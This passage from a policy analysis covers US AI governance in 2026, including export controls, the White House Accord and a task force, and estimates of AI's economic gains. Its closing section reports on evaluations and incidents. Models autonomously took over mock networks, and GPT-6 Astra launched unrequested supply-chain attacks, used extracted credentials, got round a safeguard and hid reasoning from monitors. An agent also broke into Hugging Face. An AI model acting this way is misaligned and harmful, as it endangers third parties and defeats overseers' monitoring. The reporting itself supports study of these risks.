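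The government published no reasons. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. It understood the method to be essentially asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would halt nearly all new releases, since none can yet make a model that resists every jailbreak. Anthropic was defending its own product, and without the government's evidence outsiders cannot tell whether it described the problem fairly.

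Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June. Anthropic had added more safeguards by then, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the controls lasted 18 days and quotes a letter in which Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required". Trump may well have had this episode in mind when he told Axios that month that his administration hadn't liked what Anthropic was doing.

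The directive shows that officials were willing to take a popular commercial product off the market over a suspected risk of misuse, which is hard to reconcile with Trump's statement in January that weaponised AI did not concern him. Because the administration had opposed general rules, it had no settled procedure and had to improvise with a law that Congress wrote for other purposes. Anthropic said it agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute, with fair rules and technical evidence.

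An earlier dispute makes the government's motive harder to judge. In February, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, declared it a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that an enemy might exploit. Officials already at odds with Anthropic may have been quicker to act against it in June, though they may also have had good evidence that they couldn't publish.

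### The Accord

After the OpenAI escape in July and similar incidents at other laboratories, Trump turned to the companies. On 29 September, executives from Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft, which had signed a testing agreement with CAISI in May, did not join.

The companies made four commitments, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz. They will introduce robust internal controls to monitor what their models can do, create internal teams to do this monitoring, work with independent outside auditors, and set up an independent committee to supervise the teams. The auditors will assess whether systems work as their designers intended, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The companies also promised to work to ensure that their tools do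 not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". They made this promise about loss of control at the White House, two weeks after Trump had called the whole idea a hoax.

The agreement appears to have no legal force, as El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* noted, and Trump has called it only "morally binding". None of the four commitments obliges a company to hold back a model that its auditor considers dangerous. The companies also hire the auditors. They hire their financial auditors too, but those auditors work under a regulator and follow standards that took decades to develop. The promises may be partly enforceable, because the FTC can sue a company that deceives its customers. A public promise that the company had no intention of keeping might count as deception, though nobody has tested that with the Accord.

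On the same day, Trump signed the order that renames the technology. It applies to federal agencies' official communications, where the law allows. It gives agencies no new powers or duties over AI models, so it matters here mainly as a sign of how the White House wants people to feel about AI.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it and leads it with three other officials: Andrew Ferguson, chair of the FTC; Emil Michael, under secretary of defence for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* profiles lawyers and businessmen. Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, Michael was Uber's chief business officer, and Kupor was a managing partner at the venture capital firm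 Andreessen Horowitz. None of the profiles mentions a career in AI research or safety engineering.

Trump said the group's task was to make sure that America "continues to lead the World" and to deal with companies, consumers, religious organisations and others on the government's behalf. Clayton has sounded more cautious. According to CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026), he told senators at his confirmation hearing that when something is "both an opportunity and a threat, you better get your arms around it". El Cronista reported that he has pointed to finance as a model because regulators there worked with the industry to find ways of measuring risk. The comparison is reasonable, but the Force lacks the powers over AI companies that regulators have over banks, whose books they can inspect and whose business they can restrict if they dislike what they find.

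Kupor gave the fullest account of the group's thinking in a television interview on 12 October, which MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* summarised. He said that developers must test their products before release and tell the government when something goes wrong, and that the government would not simply take their word for it. He suggested that outside auditors might report to company boards while officials could still check the results and enforce the law. He thought existing product liability law would cover some of the harm. He opposed a general slowdown, arguing that other countries would carry on.

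If the Force adopted Kupor's idea about enforcement, it would go well beyond the Accord. Liability law is a weaker answer to catastrophic risk, because a company could not pay for a disaster on that scale, and the threat of a lawsuit deters it only up to the amount it has to lose.

The group held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter. It has 120 days from then, until 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. According to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, the group commissioned a report from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology on risks in three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and technologies with both civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability". The last was not on CAISI's list in 2025.

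According to a White House account cited by Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. In a joint statement that week, however, the four leaders told AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility", though they had no penalty to attach to the warning. Michael is building a system through which laboratories would warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Clayton is running a working group on the Accord with Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director.

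The White House's AI task force does not include CISA. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) cites experts who said the group could struggle to work with the operators of critical infrastructure without CISA. The omission is puzzling because the June order had given CISA a role in nearly everything it set up, including defending federal networks and deciding which models count as frontier models.

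The group met again on 12 November and mainly discussed infrastructure. Michael described progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Companies had often disclosed their agents' escapes weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them. The members also discussed how to get banks, energy firms and emergency services to report attacks without fear of being sued. A 2015 law already protected companies that share information about digital threats, but was due to expire in December. IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* pointed out that the administration had still not made any reporting compulsory.

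On 3 December officials met the companies that had signed the Accord and agreed dates with them, as reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*:

| Date | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls that keep models from getting into systems in unexpected ways |
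| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet and review compliance |

The dates make the Accord easier to check, since one can see whether a company has an auditor on 1 January. But the auditors are due a month before the minimum standards that they might measure a company against, and the White House statement describes these as the companies' own internal standards. The commitment about board committees is weaker than the others because the companies "will aim" to meet it.

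The officials also repeated the government's assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography, the codes that protect banking and communications. This is much better than a general reassurance that AI is safe, because it concerns a particular danger in the near future and a specialist could disprove it if it were false.

### Congress after the midterms

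All the measures of 2026 rest on executive authority or company promises, and a later president could drop them as easily as Trump dropped Biden's. Only Congress can make them last. The main bills before it are the FRONTIER Act, the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representative Ted Lieu supports, and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. None has become law, and any that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

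They will do so in a different Congress, because Democrats won control of both chambers in November. The majority chooses the committee chairs, who decide which bills get a hearing and can compel officials and executives to testify or hand over documents. Democrats could therefore find out how CAISI's tests have gone, or why Lutnick acted against Fable, without passing a law. They can also refuse to pass a bill that overrides state AI laws unless it replaces them with a federal safety standard.

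It will be much harder for them to impose such a standard. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, and Trump can veto what passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, which would require many Republican votes. Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI, according to El Cronista, even though some industry leaders have asked for it. The most likely way to pass a binding rule is probably to attach it to a bill he needs, such as the annual defence bill.

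### Does the record amount to playing down the risk?

Critics say the administration downplays AI's risks in four ways, and their case is weakest on measurement. The administration kept the testing institute it inherited, signed up more companies and ordered a classified process for measuring cyber capabilities. It has now commissioned a broad report on risk. Coverage still has gaps. Companies can decline to take part, the June order covers only hacking, and loss of control did not become an official subject of study until late 2026.

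Trump has acknowledged AI's risks more openly in official documents than in his speeches. The Action Plan warned about weapons, and in June he signed an order acknowledging that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations". But few voters read executive orders, and many more will have heard his claim that "the whole thing is a hoax". This is playing the risk down in the strict sense, because his public denial contradicts evidence that his administration accepts in its own planning.

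The charge that the government has failed to act is only partly fair. Officials have strengthened federal networks and took Fable off the market. But they have put no lasting legal duty on any developer, and they ended the legal duty that Biden had created.

The strongest evidence that the government is playing down catastrophic risks is its effort to stop states from acting. Trump moved against state AI laws after Congress had refused to, and he didn't exempt laws on catastrophic risk. Sacks's worry about 1,200 state laws is a reason to replace them with one national standard, but there still isn't one.

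Defenders of the record can argue that it matters more than the rhetoric. In their view, Trump talks to markets and voters while his officials test models, repair networks and secure company commitments that no earlier president obtained. Voluntary measures can be in place within weeks, whereas a law takes years and may be out of date when it arrives. This matters because models change every few months. The trend also supports their view, since almost every step from the spring of 2026 was towards more oversight, and the Force's interest in checking companies' claims suggests that more may follow.

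Critics answer that voluntary steps work only while companies want to take them. A developer falling behind a rival has the strongest reason to skip a test or delay a report, and that is when the test would be most useful. The late disclosures of 2026 suggest that this is a problem even among companies that say they care about safety. Civil servants and company boards are also less likely to press for costly precautions against something that the president calls a hoax.

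The defenders are right that policy has been more cautious than Trump's language, particularly about cyberattacks and weapons. The critics have the better case on loss of control, since the government has so far answered with only a commissioned report and a set of promises. Officials will have a chance to show that they will do more in the new year if a company misses one of the deadlines it agreed to in December.

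## How large the economic gains are

The administration's case starts from the size of AI's economic gains, and the most visible sign of them is company spending. Capital Economics forecasts that the "hyperscalers", firms such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta that run the largest data centres, will roughly double their spending to $800 billion in 2026 and reach $1 trillion in 2027, as reported in CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth*. Not all of that spending is on AI. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff note, observe that servers and networking gear made up only about a third of Amazon's property and equipment at the end of 2025. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, counted by type of asset rather than by company, and put American investment in data centres and their equipment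 at about $840 billion a year, or 2½% of the economy, a larger share than the telecoms boom of the late 1990s reached.

This money is a cost to the companies that spend it. How much it adds to the country's output depends first on who produces what they buy.

### How an imported chip enters GDP

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of what a country produces in a year. Statisticians can estimate it by adding up what people buy:

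GDP = C + I + G + X − M

Here C is household consumption, I is investment, G is government purchases, X is exports and M is imports. Imports have a minus sign because the first three terms include goods from abroad, which the country did not produce.

Suppose a company spends $100 on a data centre, $60 of it on imported chips and servers. Investment rises by $100 and imports by $60, so GDP rises by $40, the value of the work that American builders and suppliers did. The imported equipment adds nothing to the country's output until somebody uses it, though buying it hasn't made the country poorer. If GDP grew by $80 that year, an economist who looks only at investment will attribute 125% of growth to the data centre, while one who subtracts the imports will attribute 50%.

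Growth also depends on the change in spending rather than its level. If the company spends $100 again the next year, with the same imports, the data centre adds nothing to that year's growth. AI investment could therefore stay at a record high without adding to growth.

The real import share is probably higher than in the example. TechRadar's *'Basically zero'* put the imported share of a data centre's cost at about 75%. It also reported that Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, argued that AI investment had "basically zero" effect on growth in 2025. AI-related products made up 23% of all American imports that year, according to a Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis study reported by Fortune (2026). Imports of these products had grown by 73% since 2023, while all other imports had grown by 3%.

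### Why the estimates differ

The best-known large figure comes from Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired President Barack Obama's Council of Economic Advisers. In 2025 he calculated that information-processing equipment and software made up only 4% of GDP but accounted for 92% of its growth in the first half of that year. Excluding them, growth was at an annual rate of 0.1%. The calculation did not subtract imports. *Data center investment drives US economy growth* (Hill, 2025) reported Furman's caveat that the economy would probably have grown anyway without the boom, because interest rates would have been lower. The belief that Semafor described within the administration, that AI powers virtually all growth, is close to Furman's figure but leaves out this caveat.

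Estimates of AI's share of growth depend on the method used. For the year to the second quarter of 2026, the Dutch bank ING put the share at 50% when it counted all information-processing equipment, software and data-centre construction, and at 44% when it counted only computers and software. Subtracting net imports of computers and chips from the narrower measure lowered the share to 36%.

Soto and colleagues made a similar calculation. They added up the contributions of software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then subtracted net imports of computers and parts, excluding an estimated share that went to consumers. For the first quarter of 2026, this gave 0.73 percentage points of the economy's 2.1% annual growth, or about a third, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). Without the 0.45 points subtracted for imports, the share would have been more than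 half. Even the net figure includes much that is unrelated to AI, such as power for factories and ordinary bookkeeping software, because the national accounts don't record AI separately.

The first official estimate put annual growth in the third quarter at 3.4%, according to Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026), while the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported 4.3% in late November. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) found that investment in computers and software was about equal to imports of computers and chips, so the two roughly cancelled out. Kommersant's article claimed that AI was holding growth back, because equipment imports had taken 1.5 percentage points off it, but that counts the imports and leaves out the matching investment.

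All these figures divide up the growth that occurred. They don't show what would have happened without AI, which is more useful to know. Furman tried to estimate that in November 2026 with a model that the Federal Reserve uses for its own forecasts. He took the amount by which data-centre spending exceeded its earlier trend, which had reached 1.3% of GDP, and assumed that 75% of it went on imports. The model also allowed for the Fed raising interest rates in response, which discourages house-building and other investment. In the simulation, the buildout had raised GDP by a total of about 0.3% between mid-2024 and the third quarter of 2026, or roughly $100 billion of extra output a year.

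Furman's estimate doubled to 0.6% when he included the rise in share prices, because shareholders who feel richer spend more. He cautioned that the estimate came from one model and was "not the definitive truth". It also leaves out any productivity gain from using AI, which he thought was beginning but still small. It is still the best available answer to the claim about growth, because it compares the economy with a plausible alternative. By this estimate, AI has so far made the country slightly richer, and half of the gain could disappear if the stock market fell.

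Some of the spending has also displaced other investment. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%, according to Furman, and factory construction fell by 22% in a year.

### What people produce with AI

AI can make the country lastingly richer only if the people who use it produce more. Programmers are a good group to study because they adopted AI early and their employers keep detailed records of their work.

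*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. It measured output in pull requests, which are packages of code changes that colleagues normally check before adding them to the product. Pull requests rose from 21.2 per active developer per month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

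Much else changed in that time, including the pressure to meet the target. To separate out AI's effect, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, relative to colleagues whose use did not change in the same month. They estimated a 46% increase in output at the April 2026 level of use. Two methods that compared developers only with colleagues who had not yet started gave average effects of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers think those methods understate a gain that grows with practice. They also describe the company as an unusually favourable case because it did not limit the use of AI tools. The gain was much smaller in the company's older code.

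As output grew, monthly spending on one AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer within nine months. Each reviewer had twice as many pull requests to check, and the share that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68% as automated review took over some of the work. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is mildly reassuring about quality. But the number of pull requests doesn't show whether customers got anything they wanted.

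*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. With the latest autonomous AI agents, coding activity rose by 180%, but the number of projects rose by only 50% and the number of releases to users by only 30%. App stores offered somewhat more new apps, but total app use did not rise.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to steps that still need a person. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. A standard formula shows what this implies. If AI effort A and human effort H start at 1 and matter equally, output is

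Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponents follow from the elasticity. Doubling A while H stays the same raises output by about 21%. Even an infinite A would raise it by only 26%, because people become the bottleneck. The equal weights are invented, but the example shows why a tool can triple the speed of one task and change the final product little.

In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 40% of large firms were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit remained at 37%. Firms surveyed in *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) perceived larger productivity gains than they could measure.

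Part of the reason is that most people use AI lightly. About 18% of firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, according to a Census Bureau survey that asks firms of all sizes whether they have used it in the past two weeks (Allen 2026, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy*). A survey of nearly 6,000 senior managers in four countries put adoption at 69% (American Action Forum, *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*). The surveys cover different firms and ask different questions, and larger firms are more likely to use AI. Among workers, 41% used generative AI in their jobs in November 2025, but for just under 6% of working hours, according to Federal Reserve estimates reported in Realtid's *AI ökar tempot*. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues 2026) found that in most occupations and tasks, fewer than half of workers had adopted it.

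Unsurprisingly, then, the national figures show little effect from AI. American productivity growth has picked up in recent years, and Imas argued in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* in March 2026 that newly revised data showed signs of AI's influence. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve, disagree in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, saying that the pickup mostly began before generative AI had spread. Soto and colleagues compare industries and find that productivity is growing faster in those most exposed to AI, such as finance and information, but it was also growing faster there before AI arrived. The gap would be better evidence of AI's effect if it had widened since then, but it hasn't clearly done so.

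Large gains could still come later. Businesses usually need years to reorganise around a new general-purpose technology, and they pay for this before they benefit from it. Carollo and colleagues themselves think AI will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity.

### Whether AI is producing jobs

The best evidence for Trump's prediction that AI would be a tremendous producer of jobs comes from the boom in demand. In Furman's simulation, data centres and higher share prices together had lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.3 percentage points, or roughly half a million people. But these jobs come from building AI and from shareholders' spending, and most would disappear if the boom ended. They provide little evidence of how employment changes when employers use AI.

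Carollo and colleagues describe AI's effects on the labour market so far as small and somewhat mixed. Beginners seem to have fared worst. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University study payroll records in their project *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*. Their August 2026 update found no widespread displacement, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Research cited by Soto and colleagues suggests that the gap comes more from slower hiring than from layoffs. It would be easy to miss in the national unemployment rate, which has remained moderate.

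AI may not be the only cause. Realtid reported that job advertisements have fallen by almost 32% since ChatGPT launched in late 2022, but the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates steeply at the time. Remote work may also have contributed. Natalia Emanuel, Emma Harrington and Amanda Pallais found in *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* that software engineers received more feedback when they sat near their teammates, and that this mattered most for junior staff. Employers whose staff work from home may therefore find beginners less worth training, with or without AI. The jobs most exposed to AI are largely desk jobs that people can do at home, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

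If AI caused much of the gap, the harm could last beyond the first missed job, because people learn a trade by doing its simpler tasks. A firm that stops hiring juniors saves money now but may lack experienced staff in ten years.

So far, AI has brought neither abundant jobs nor mass unemployment. David Mericle of Goldman Sachs does not expect it to displace workers faster until at least 2028, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street sees US growth slowing in 2027 as AI boom fades*.

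### From one per cent to an explosion

Long-run forecasts differ far more than estimates of recent growth. The most influential low forecast comes from *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* by Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. If a task accounts for 1% of the economy's costs and becomes 10% cheaper, total costs fall by 0.1%. The paper therefore estimates the productivity gain by multiplying the share of tasks affected by the average cost saving.

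Acemoglu worked out the share in two steps. Earlier research suggested that AI could affect about 20% of the economy's tasks, weighted by their value. A study of computer vision suggested that automating such a task would pay within ten years in about 23% of cases. Multiplying the two gives 4.6%. For the saving, he drew on experiments in which AI cut the labour cost of writing and customer-service tasks by an average of 27%. Labour is only a little over half of the cost of the affected work, so the total saving was 14.4%. The result was

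0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

or about 0.66% more productivity over a whole decade. With the extra investment that this would attract, GDP would end up roughly 1% higher. Acemoglu concluded that "it is difficult to arrive at very large macroeconomic gains", in words that Wells (2026), in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*, quoted.

The method is transparent, so other assumptions are easy to test. If automating all the exposed tasks were profitable, rather than just 23% of them, the same saving would give a 2.9% gain. If AI affected half of all tasks and halved their cost, the gain would be 25%. Acemoglu took his inputs from studies of much weaker systems than those of 2026, and they now look low. But the gap between code written and software released suggests that savings on individual tasks overstate the gains that reach customers. The calculation leaves out major scientific advances, which Acemoglu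 thought unlikely to have much effect within ten years.

The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, used a similar task-based method in 2025 with more optimistic inputs. It estimated that generative AI could substantially change about 40% of current GDP, and that savings would grow as firms learned to use it. It still projected that AI would raise GDP by only 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075. The projected boost to annual growth peaks in the early 2030s at about 0.2 percentage points and then fades, because each task becomes cheaper only once.

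*Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), by Trump's Council of Economic Advisers, was more ambitious. It compared AI with the Industrial Revolution, after which the countries that industrialised first pulled far ahead. To match that, AI would have to keep raising the growth rate for decades, which a one-off saving on existing tasks cannot do.

Some economists have modelled how AI could greatly speed up economic growth. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), which defines "explosive" growth as about ten times as fast as today's, or around 30% a year. At that rate the economy doubles in less than three years. In many growth models, doubling the number of workers and machines doubles output, and the larger workforce also has more ideas, so output eventually more than doubles. In the past this process was limited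 because people, unlike machines, can't be manufactured. If AI could do nearly everything a worker does, companies could spend their profits on more AI workers, which would produce more output and ideas, and the proceeds would pay for still more AI workers.

Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks. They judged such growth plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but thought high confidence in it was unwarranted. Bottlenecks look like the most serious objection. As long as some essential step needs a person, or a laboratory experiment that takes two years, extra AI adds less and less, as in the formula for programmers. In the models, these diminishing returns are avoided only if AI takes over nearly every step.

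The disagreement is largely about what AI will be able to do and how widely people will let it be used across the economy. Recent growth figures can't settle either question. A reader who thinks AI will remain a helpful tool should expect a gain of a few per cent over a decade or two, while someone who expects it to replace most workers, including researchers, can reasonably expect far more.

### What GDP misses, and who gains

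GDP is a poor measure of AI's benefits to health. A new medicine adds its sales to GDP, but it may be worth far more to the patient than its price. American agencies value a statistical life at around $13 million, a figure derived from what people pay to avoid small risks. By that standard, a treatment that prevented 10,000 deaths a year would be worth $130 billion annually, even if it were cheap and added little to GDP. That is more than Furman estimates the whole buildout now adds to GDP.

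The use of AI in science gives some basis for hope. Carollo and colleagues think AI is speeding up research in general, and they mention AlphaFold, a system biologists already use to predict the shapes of proteins. But predicting a protein's shape is only the start of developing a medicine. Doctors still have to follow patients for months or years to find out whether the medicine works, so the number of lives that AI-assisted research will save is also a forecast.

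GDP can also overstate AI's economic gains because it doesn't subtract the value lost as equipment wears out. An AI chip may need replacing within several years, while a railway lasts for decades, so some of each year's AI spending will soon go to replacing old chips rather than adding capacity.

The gains so far have gone mainly to people who own shares. Seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT appeared, according to Furman. Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* cites a study that attributes about half of consumption growth in 2025 to rising wealth. By contrast, the country's total wage bill grew by only 0.6% after inflation in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable*.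 People who own no shares still face higher computer prices because of the boom and, where it has pushed up interest rates, more expensive mortgages.

AI has also benefited people outside the stock market. The Indian Express' *For one small business, AI was key to a quick start* describes how Michelle Turner, a Virginia woman with no business degree, used AI to plan a mental health service for foster children and prepare her pitch to investors. Her company now has 16 employees. If many people did the same, AI would create jobs much as Trump promised, though nobody has yet shown this happening nationally.

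### The AI that the largest gains require

The gains in the modest forecasts would require little more than wider use of systems like today's. A hospital that uses AI to write up notes, or a shop that uses it to answer customers, doesn't need a model that can plan for weeks without supervision. A government could restrict the most dangerous capabilities and keep most of these gains, although current models already carry some risk of misuse, particularly in cyberattacks.

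Explosive growth, however, requires AI that can do research, run long projects and make decisions without waiting for a person. An AI would need similar abilities to escape human control. Medical research poses a similar problem, since knowledge that helps a scientist design a treatment can also help someone design a pathogen. Some of the benefit may come from narrow tools such as AlphaFold, which cannot carry out plans of their own, but the most ambitious predictions are based on much more general systems.

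The company that He and colleagues studied already shows this connection on a small scale. Its output was limited by how quickly people could check code. It increased output partly by having machines do more of the checking, with no measured fall in quality so far. If firms did the same with systems that could do serious damage, they would gain speed by removing a safeguard.

Investors are also paying today for gains that may depend on such systems. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics told CBS News that spending at the current pace would make sense only if the major AI companies earned about $2 trillion a year by the early 2030s, which he thought very unlikely. AI office assistants alone might not bring in that much. So the boom in share prices, which accounts for half of the measured gain in Furman's simulation, is partly a bet on AI far more capable than today's, whose risks nobody has yet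 been able to measure.

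## What tests and incidents show about the risks

Nobody can run an experiment on a catastrophe, so the direct evidence is about its preconditions. Controlled tests measure what AI models can do, and sometimes what they do unasked, under conditions that researchers choose. Incidents show what happens when those conditions no longer hold. In 2026, several of the most serious incidents began as tests and reached real companies.

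### Simulated cyberattacks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, built a mock company network called The Last Ones. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the 32 steps required to take it over. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model, which Anthropic had withheld from general release, was the first to complete all the steps, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner exercises.

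The researchers had told the model to attack and given it access to the network, which nobody was defending. The model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself. It could not say whether the model would succeed against strong defences, but weak defences are common.

AISI reported that a later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It also completed Cooling Tower, an industrial-equipment simulation that no model had solved before, in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, though Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gave an earlier AISI figure of two in ten. These samples are too small to rank the models, since three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere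 from about 7% to 65%. But even one success shows that a model can carry out the whole attack.

Such abilities also spread to open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. According to AISI, the leading ones perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. If the current gap holds, open models would match the Mythos Preview of April 2026 by about the end of the year, though an average may not apply to one exceptional model. A company can monitor customers who use its model on its own servers, but not people who run a downloaded copy.

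In September GPT-6 Astra became the first model OpenAI has rated "Critical", the highest level on its scale of cyber capability. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company responded with stricter isolation, encryption of the stored model and closer monitoring. A developer may gain from calling its model dangerously capable, so an outside check is useful. The security company Irregular tested Astra on current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found large gains over a comparison model on easy, medium and hard challenges, but neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite".

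### Attacks that nobody requested

These results matter most for misuse, where a person decides to attack. To judge the risk of loss of control, researchers need to know whether a model will attack without being told to.

AISI reported on 28 September that Astra made unrequested supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people rely on. A pre-release version of Astra completed such an attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, 2026). OpenAI's filters against cyber misuse were off during the tests.

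Astra behaved better than Sol in OpenAI's own tests. In a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks from inside the company, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour, according to OpenAI's system card, which describes the model's tests. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives the counts as 34 for Astra and 73 for Sol. In one flagged case, Astra read workplace messages using a credential it had extracted, and in another it altered a script to get round a safeguard. It also searched for credentials more often than Sol.

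Both sets of results could be right, because ordinary programming rarely gives a model much reason to attack anyone. Astra's rate is about one serious flag per 1,600 tasks. At that rate, a company whose agents completed a million similar tasks a day would receive more than 600 serious flags daily.

OpenAI lists "evaluation awareness", a model's ability to recognise a test, among the limitations of its results. Campus Technology reported that the company also found Astra better at controlling what appears in its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Developers read this reasoning to catch misbehaviour. OpenAI's safety overview for Astra therefore calls for checks that do not depend on the chain of thought. Astra's cleaner record is good news, but it is weaker evidence than the same record would be from a model that developers could read more reliably.

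### Help with biological weapons

The best experiment on biological weapons gives some support to people who think the danger is exaggerated. Leading models outperform experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge, but someone with the right instructions may still fail in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) therefore tested 153 novices on practical laboratory tasks in a randomised trial. It found no significant benefit from using language models on the main measure.

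The trial deserves more weight than most studies of the subject. The researchers fixed their analysis plan before seeing who had received which treatment, and independent judges assessed the results. Earlier hands-on studies involved ten people or fewer.

Even so, 153 people is a small sample if few of them are likely to succeed. For example, if the trial had two equal groups and 5% of novices could do the work without AI, it would have only about an 80% chance of detecting an increase to 20%, and it could easily miss an increase to 10%. The models also dated from mid-2025, so the result is weak evidence about those released since.

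In its June 2026 *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5, a newer model, had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons, but warned that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That warning is compatible with the trial, because an experienced team already has the practical skills that the novices lacked and might gain more from expert advice.

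Developers can also remove dangerous material from a model's training data. AISI found in October that this worked well for open-weight protein models, but that further training by a user might undo its effect. The evidence on biology is much weaker than the evidence on hacking. It consists largely of written tests and companies' judgements of their own models, and the one large practical trial found no clear effect.

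### The attack on Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's AI models and data, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, but it did not know whose agent it was. Five days later OpenAI said that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, the same day as an independent account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI under control.

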